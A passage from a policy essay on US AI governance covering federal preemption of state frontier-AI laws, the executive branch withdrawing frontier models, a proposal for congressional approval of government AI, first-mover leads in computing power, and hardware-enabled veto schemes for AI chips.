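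Once states had passed even modest laws, companies that disliked them could no longer rely on Congress doing nothing, because they needed a federal law to remove the state rules.

### Four attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the House passed a budget reconciliation bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Bullock writes that this moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

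The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the state laws survived without the help of the filibuster, because the moratorium's supporters needed only 50 senators and the vice president and could not get them.

President Trump next tried to act alone. In December 2025, he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state's AI law. The order could lead to lawsuits, but it did not repeal any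 state law. A year later, California's law was in force and New York was registering developers under its own.

In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to replace state rules with a national standard. The request had no legal force, and Congress had not granted it by early December.

The fourth attempt went further because its supporters offered federal safety rules and funding in return. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for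 violating the safety rules. The draft would also have given a federal AI standards center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The state laws probably helped produce this offer. In 2025, Obernolte supported a moratorium that gave its opponents almost nothing. A year later he needed a Democratic partner, and Democrats could keep the state laws just by refusing. But bargaining was only part of the reason. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, moved her to support the draft.

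Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that day. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will expire with the current Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first.

### How much state law would the bills remove?

Lawyers disagreed about the reach of the June draft. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and also override a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. Bullock thinks courts would have read the draft much more broadly, because they tend to ask what a state law does in practice. For example, when California banned the sale of certain meat, the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the ban because the ban worked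 as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might count as regulating AI development if companies had to retrain their models to obey it. Bullock expected the draft to override parts of Texas's AI law too, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, though he called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

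The July bill is narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this clause. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. This is close to the exchange Bullock had recommended, in which states give up particular rules in return for stronger federal versions.

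### One national rule or many state rules

"Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," Obernolte and Trahan argued in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty, so a model developed in California can help someone attack a power grid in Ohio. A California law may also determine how a company tests a model that Texans use, even though Texans have no say in that law. Separate state definitions and deadlines add work for companies, and more states could add their own.

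Bullock gives a stronger argument for federal action, which is that the federal government is better able to enforce a complicated rule. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors who want business have a reason to be lenient. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. The June draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, set minimum standards, restrict conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of bad auditors. The federal government also has far more technical staff, and only it can handle the most serious national-security risks. Building that expertise takes years, so Bullock wants Congress to start before an emergency.

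Supporters of state action answer that the states have acted while Congress hasn't. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the June draft would turn today's floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. State laws also gave Congress a model, and Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from California's SB 53. States can also correct their mistakes, as Colorado did when it replaced a controversial law on algorithmic bias with lighter requirements.

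Both sides have a point. A federal standard with strong enforcement would probably be better than three state laws on the day it passed, but a federal law written in 2026 might stay in force long after AI had outgrown it. Bullock notes that state AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so Congress could take away the states' power to respond to changes in AI and then fail to respond itself.

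The July bill could cause this kind of drift. It defines a frontier model by the same figure of 10²⁶ operations and lets a Commerce Department official raise that threshold, but the summary describes no power to lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computation, the law would cover fewer of those models until Congress amended it.

An expiry date on the ban would limit the problem. Suppose Congress passed the June draft's three-year ban on state AI development laws at the start of 2027. Until 2030, a deadlock in Congress would keep the states out, which would suit developers who prefer the federal rules. After that, a deadlock would let the states regulate again, and those developers would need a new law to stop them. Trahan's office gives no end date for the narrower ban in the July bill. If that ban is permanent, any later deadlock will leave the federal ceiling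 in place.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They will be able to block any preemption bill they dislike, but their own AI law will need some Republican votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

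If the parties can't agree, the state laws stay. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins, so any negotiations over a federal law that year will concern rules that companies already have to follow. That gives developers who want a single standard more reason to accept strict federal duties. It may also lead Democrats to ask for more. Their House commission on AI said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

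### Two models withdrawn without a new law

While Congress debated what to do about frontier models, the executive branch began deciding when companies could release them. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary system under which the government could examine advanced models before release. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a plan to vet models for national-security risks 30 days before they are released. The order stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created such a requirement without statutory authority, which the order did not claim.

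Ten days later, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which Congress had long ago authorized the executive branch to impose on sensitive technology. The department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, and applied the controls to Mythos as well. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from everyone. It restored both models on July 1.

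According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards, and involved no formal testing or agreed threshold for danger. Bullock allows that the decision may have been wise, depending on how serious the weakness was, but he objects that officials used laws not designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process. The Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic in court over designating it a supply-chain risk, so outsiders had trouble telling whether safety was the real motive.

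On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. No statute required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The administration approved a wider release in July.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October, describes the result as de facto licensing and notes that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered. Adam Conner had made the same argument in August for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He warned that without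 public rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other.

The power to block bills in Congress didn't prevent this, because the administration didn't need a new law, and that power now protects what the administration did. The president could veto a bill to take the power away, and either 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain the veto. Courts can still overrule the executive, but only if someone sues, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply. The best argument for leaving the executive some power of this kind is speed, since Congress is unlikely to pass a law in the days after someone discovers a dangerous flaw.

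The FRONTIER Act would preserve the government's power to suspend a model, but the model would become available again if officials took no further action. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new written finding. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, though a president might still claim some other reason for an export order.

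### Banning some government AI until Congress approves it

The government, too, can usually use AI until somebody stops it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes reversing this default for the uses most open to abuse. Congress would list certain "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. Using AI in those areas would be illegal until Congress passed a law approving a specific system.

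O'Keefe's reason is that the people who work for the government are a check on it. Soldiers and civil servants have consciences and careers, and can go to prison for breaking the law, so a president who orders something illegal has to worry that they will refuse. But agencies could build AI systems that always obey, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. He compares choosing such a system to choosing the head of a department, whom the Senate has to confirm.

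One of his examples is a system that combines tax-funded camera footage, mortgage applications, purchased data and intelligence files to look for crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It might catch thousands of criminals whom the police would have missed. A malicious government could also use it against political opponents while exempting allies, and defendants find selective prosecution very hard to prove.

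O'Keefe doubts Congress can write rules for every such danger in advance. Judging one finished proposal is easier. The president would submit a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and a list of who could use it. Congress could add conditions before voting. Agencies could build and test prototypes without approval, and Congress would exempt narrow AI tools in advance. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

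This would change the effect of gridlock. The table shows how many Senate votes are needed to block a decision if all 100 senators vote and the president wants the system.

| Situation | If Congress does nothing | Senators who can keep it that way |
|---|---|---|
| No law forbids the system | The agency can use it | 34, by sustaining a veto |
| O'Keefe's ban applies | The agency can't use it | 41, by filibuster |
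| Congress has approved it permanently | The agency can keep using it | 34, by sustaining a veto |
| Congress has approved it for two years | The agency must stop after two years | 41, by filibuster |

Under the ban, gridlock would protect people an abusive government might target, but it would also help criminals the system would have caught. The delay would hurt agencies, the companies that sell to them, and victims of crime. A senator who didn't much care about the system could demand an unrelated favor in exchange for his vote.

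A permanent approval would give the advantage back to the executive. If agents later misused the system, Congress would have to pass another law to stop them, and the president could veto it. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems, along with reporting requirements and a rule that breaking any required safeguard cancels the approval. But expiry dates may become less effective as agencies come to depend on AI. An agency that had replaced most of its investigators could tell Congress that it would solve hardly any crimes without a renewal. Congress might then accept almost any terms, much as Oregon's voters did when the alternative was closing the schools.

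O'Keefe's ban would first have to become law, and the president has little reason to sign a bill that limits him. Until the ban is enacted, gridlock favors the executive branch.

### Could Congress handle the approvals?

O'Keefe thinks the most compelling objection is that Congress is too polarized and has too little expertise to make these decisions. The government might go without useful AI because legislators couldn't agree, or because one party wanted the other's president to fail. O'Keefe accepts that an overly broad ban would damage *state capacity*, a government's ability to carry out its tasks.

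He replies that letting the executive branch transform itself with AI, without closer supervision by Congress, would be disastrous. Detailed control also has precedent. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major weapons purchases. He would exempt many agencies from the ban entirely and create a congressional office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party and some shared staff.

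The ban's limited scope answers part of the objection well, since delay would not affect most government work. The new office would help members understand a proposal, but it wouldn't give them a reason to cooperate, and O'Keefe admits that such resources are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber". His comparison with Senate confirmation also makes approval sound easier than it would be, because a nominee needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an AI system would need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

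Congress could reduce the delay by guaranteeing each proposal a vote by a fixed date and exempting it from the filibuster, as it has sometimes done for trade agreements. The ban would still apply unless Congress approved the proposal, but 41 senators could no longer keep it in place by themselves. The protection would be weakest when the president's party controlled both chambers, because a president who wanted to misuse the system would need no votes from the other party.

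## The first mover in AI, and a proposal for shared vetoes over AI chips

Under O'Keefe's ban, the US government would have to wait for Congress before using some AI systems. The companies and countries that build AI mostly don't have to wait for anybody. If one of them is already ahead when the others gain a veto over new rules, the veto may protect its lead. The argument has three premises:

1. One actor leads in AI when the parties agree that each of them can veto new rules.
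2. The leader vetoes any rule that would transfer part of its lead to the others.
3. The leader can keep growing without anyone's permission.

If all three are true, shared vetoes seem to protect the *first mover*, the actor that gained its lead before there were any rules. But this also depends on how fast the followers grow.

### Sixty units against forty

Suppose country A has 60 units of computing power and country B has 40. A's computing power doubles every 12 months and B's every 18. Each country can veto any rule about how to divide computing power between them. After three years, A's has doubled three times, to 480 units, and B's has doubled twice, to 160. A's share has risen from 60 to 75 percent, although no rule has changed.

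B wants to divide the total equally. A would lose 10 units if they did this at the start and 160 units if they did it after three years, so A's veto protects more computing power as time passes.

If the growth rates are reversed, B overtakes A after about 21 months. From then on, the veto protects B, and A would gain from an equal division. After three years, A has 240 units and B has 320, so A's share has fallen to 43 percent. If both double every 12 months, A's share stays at 60 percent.

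More generally, suppose A starts with *r* times as much computing power as B, and their doubling times are *a* and *b* months. After *t* months, A has *r* × 2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*) times as much as B. The veto only stops either country from using the rules to change this ratio, so the argument also needs the premise that the leader grows at least as fast as its rivals.

### How far behind the followers are

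One way to measure a lead in AI is to see how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models trailed by similar amounts at release, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

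The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity higher, at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and put it at four to seven months, down from a previous six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute points out that such leads also give defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards.

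Followers may even be improving faster than the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so by the formula above, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla favors open models, though, and followers may be improving quickly because they can copy methods the leaders have already discovered, in which case they would slow down as they got closer.

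The leading companies are closer still to one another. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index, and Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was reported to have set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

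In AI, a follower's revenue has been growing faster than the leader's. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, a company with a third of its rival's revenue would catch up in about a year.

Countries are further apart than companies, at least in hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Yet China's best open-weight model trails the best American models by only about three months. A country's computing power is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its best model, although a country with more chips can run many more copies of that model.

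The argument applies better to countries than to companies. The United States has a large lead in computing power, but this evidence does not show that any one company has a secure lead.

### When AI speeds up its own development

A lead of a few months could matter more if AI progress accelerates. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same lead in time will mean a much larger lead in ability. The table shows how far ahead a leader is if its follower always reaches each level three months later.

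| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether this has begun. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

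The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the tests. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Many of the tests had clear answers, unlike much real work. METR also studied only Anthropic, so the results don't show whether the company is pulling away from its rivals. But if every company doubled its pace and the gaps between them stayed the same in months, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

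Companies can also use a model internally before they release it. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If the leader had used its model internally for three months, a follower that appeared to be 93 days behind would be about six months behind. The gap would be smaller if the follower also had a better private model.

Outsiders can't easily find out which is the case. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgment in November. A follower who wants to negotiate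 over a lead may not know its size until months later.

### The veto also limits the leader

Vetoes can also stop a leader from using the law to increase its lead. In the example, if A proposed a treaty that fixed B's computing power at 40 units, or a license that only a country with more than 50 units could get, B would veto it.

How much this helps B depends on how the two countries would make decisions without vetoes. If votes were proportional to computing power, A's 60 units would give it a majority, and it could pass whatever it liked. B would then badly need a veto. If each country had one vote and a third country broke ties, B might prefer no vetoes, because the third country might support an equal division.

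Real companies have reasons to seek favorable laws, as Uber did with Proposition 22. An AI company might ask for safety rules that only the richest developers can afford, or for a ban on the open-weight models that undercut its prices. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and declined to impose one. People who worry about a dominant AI company therefore have some reason to want new AI laws to be hard to pass.

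But the veto protects B from only one of A's methods. A can still buy more chips and hire more researchers, while B may have no way to catch up except through a change in the rules. The counterargument is strongest where the leader depends on government help, such as subsidies or export controls that hold back its rivals.

In the United States, it is only partly true that the leader can grow without permission. The state laws on frontier AI don't limit how fast a company can grow, but the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

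### Rose Hadshar on checks built for human speed

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries that a leader could get around vetoes and other checks entirely. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels". A group with a vast AI workforce might be able to avoid them.

Like O'Keefe, Hadshar worries that AI could replace people who might refuse to cooperate, whether in a coup or in a company the size of Amazon. She expects AI to eventually do most or all human work. A small group could then carry out projects that most people would find abhorrent, and workers would lose the leverage they get from being needed.

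She doesn't expect countries like the United States to abolish elections. In her example, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer voters the most generous government payments. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what to invest in. Voters therefore have less influence, though they keep all their formal rights.

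Faster growth makes the problem worse. If A's computing power doubled every 4 months and B's every 6, A would reach a 75 percent share in one year instead of three. A legislature that took a year to pass a law would be responding to a balance of power that no longer existed.

Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group gained this much power, so they have good reason to prevent it. Hadshar accepts this as a strong objection, but thinks they might fail to coordinate, partly because AI could make it harder for people to understand what was happening. She also says that AI tools could help large numbers of people work together. Her scenario depends on AI becoming much more capable. If AI had stopped improving when she gave the interview in December 2025, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

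She also worries that AI could enforce agreements permanently. A few powerful states might divide the world's resources among themselves and have AI systems enforce the division forever. She isn't sure this will be technically possible.

### Chips that need every state's signature

Rules that computers enforce could also give weaker states a lasting say over AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips that would follow rules several states had agreed on. Neither the technology nor such a treaty exists yet. The paper is the last of three that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), gives an overview of the design.

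Each AI chip would come with a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case. This processor would check what the chip was doing and block anything that broke the rules. For example, a rule might prohibit training a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety tests.

To change the rules, the participating states would issue a software update. The processor would install it only if all members of a small group of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, had signed it with a secret digital key. Every approver would therefore have a veto. Each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, so nobody could avoid new rules by keeping the old ones.

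Aarne and Petrie considered letting a supermajority of states change the rules. But a supermajority could then target one state, perhaps by slowing down a type of chip that it used more than the others did. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block a change alone, which would give it a veto anyway.

Like any unanimity requirement, this one protects against abuse but makes new rules slow and hard to adopt. Even the state least worried about the danger must consent to a new safety restriction.

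Aarne and Petrie also discuss a stronger veto, which would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing power. They don't expect states to use it regularly, but it would give lagging states leverage to make leading states slow down or share their technology.

Under such a veto, the leader would need permission to grow. Suppose the slower-growing country in the example uses its veto to stop the other from growing faster than it does. Both then double every 18 months, so after three years A has 240 units and B has 160.

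| Faster-growing country | A's share after three years if only redistribution needs consent | A's share if growth needs consent too |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| B | 43 percent | 60 percent |

A veto over growth helps B if A is growing faster, but if B is growing faster, it lets A keep a lead it would otherwise lose. Either way, the two countries keep the shares they had when they agreed to the veto.

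But equal growth in computing power might not keep the countries' abilities in balance. Aarne and Petrie point out that researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. A country with more computing power could use some of it to run AI systems that do this research, and they would find improvements faster.

### Four things that could happen when the states disagree

Aarne and Petrie discuss four possible fallbacks for the chips if the approvers can't agree on an update before the old one expires. The choice of fallback determines who can gain by refusing to sign.

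| Fallback | What happens without agreement | Who can gain by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | The chips stop working | A state that needs the chips less than the others do |
| Extension | The old rules continue if enough approvers sign an extension | A state that prefers the old rules |
| Restrictive baseline | The chips allow only a limited set of uses | A state that does little advanced AI research or wants others to stop |
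| Loosen-only rules | The existing rules continue, and nobody can tighten them | A state that wants to keep the existing restrictions |

A lockdown would give every approver a powerful threat. A state that used little AI could demand a lot for its signature, because states whose hospitals, banks and armed forces relied on AI would have to accept almost any terms to keep their chips running. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a lockdown would make the whole system unstable, though they acknowledge that it may be reasonable to let AI development continue only while all the major powers consent, since AI could endanger everyone.

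The proposal's basic version instead allows some of the approvers, such as a majority, to extend the old rules. With three approvers, if an extension needs all three signatures, one state can force a lockdown. If it needs two, two states can force a lockdown together, and they could use that threat to make demands of the third. If it needs only one, any state that wants to keep going can prevent a lockdown.

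Requiring only one signature creates a different problem. If new evidence of danger led all three states to approve stricter rules, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and keep using them in secret.

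A restrictive baseline would let people keep using AI for many ordinary purposes while the states negotiated. It would also guarantee that nobody could use the system to ban small-scale computing. The leader in AI research would have the most to lose, because its most advanced work would stop. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of such research indefinitely, and they think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

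Loosen-only rules would suit a world that had just had a serious AI accident. The states could first ban all large computations, then allow particular kinds as they learned which were safe. States that wanted to move slowly could refuse each new permission. But because a permission could never be withdrawn, a cautious state might refuse even one it thought was probably safe. The factory-town legislator in the carbon-tax example had a similar reason to vote against a policy he liked.

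Because the states would have no way to lower the original limit on existing chips, drift could weaken loosen-only rules, just as it could weaken the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

### A state that has escaped the rules

Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips. If it does this through a software flaw, it might be able to free a very large number of chips quickly. It would still be an approver, so it could refuse to sign any changes to the rules that bound everyone else.

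The escaped state's advantage would depend on the fallback. Suppose B, with 40 of the 100 units, has escaped. Under a lockdown, B could refuse to sign the next update and shut down all 60 of A's units. B's share of the working computing power would rise from 40 to 100 percent without B adding any chips. Under a restrictive baseline, A could continue its everyday uses of AI, but only B could do advanced research. If A could extend the old rules by itself, it would keep all 60 units running, though under restrictions that no longer applied to B.

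Loosen-only rules would also leave A's chips running, but A would need B's signature to relax the restrictions on them. In all four cases, B would have less to fear than A from a failure to agree.

Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such an escape might make some major states reject the system. They suggest an alternative in which chips would provide evidence of how they had been used but not block anything. A state that caught another cheating could then stop complying immediately. This would give the cheater less time to build a lead, but it could also set off a sudden and dangerous race, because everyone would have unrestricted chips ready to use.

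### Why the leader might not join

Neither kind of agreement would achieve much if the leading country stayed out. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when two rivals would prefer cooperation to a race. For each country, cooperation is worth 1, winning the race is worth *w*, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe for both with probability *d*. If it doesn't, a given country wins with probability *p*. That country prefers to cooperate if *w*(1 − *d*)*p* is less than 1.

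Aarne and Petrie assume that cooperation is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and the risk of catastrophe from racing is 10 percent. A country then prefers to cooperate unless its chance of winning is above about 74 percent. Two evenly matched countries would both cooperate, since racing would be worth only about 0.68 to each. But a leading country with an 80 percent chance of winning would value the race at 1.08 and refuse to cooperate. If it put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, it would value the race at 0.96 and cooperate.

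These results are sensitive to the assumptions. In the model, losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the same leader would value the race at about 1.01 even with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and would again stay out.

The leader does have some reasons to negotiate. Aarne and Petrie note that no country can make the most advanced chips alone, so the leader's growth already depends on suppliers abroad. They also suggest that the lagging country could offer concessions to make cooperation more attractive. The small states got their equal votes in the Senate in much the same way. A leading country could ask for rules that left most of its lead in place, then use its veto to keep them.
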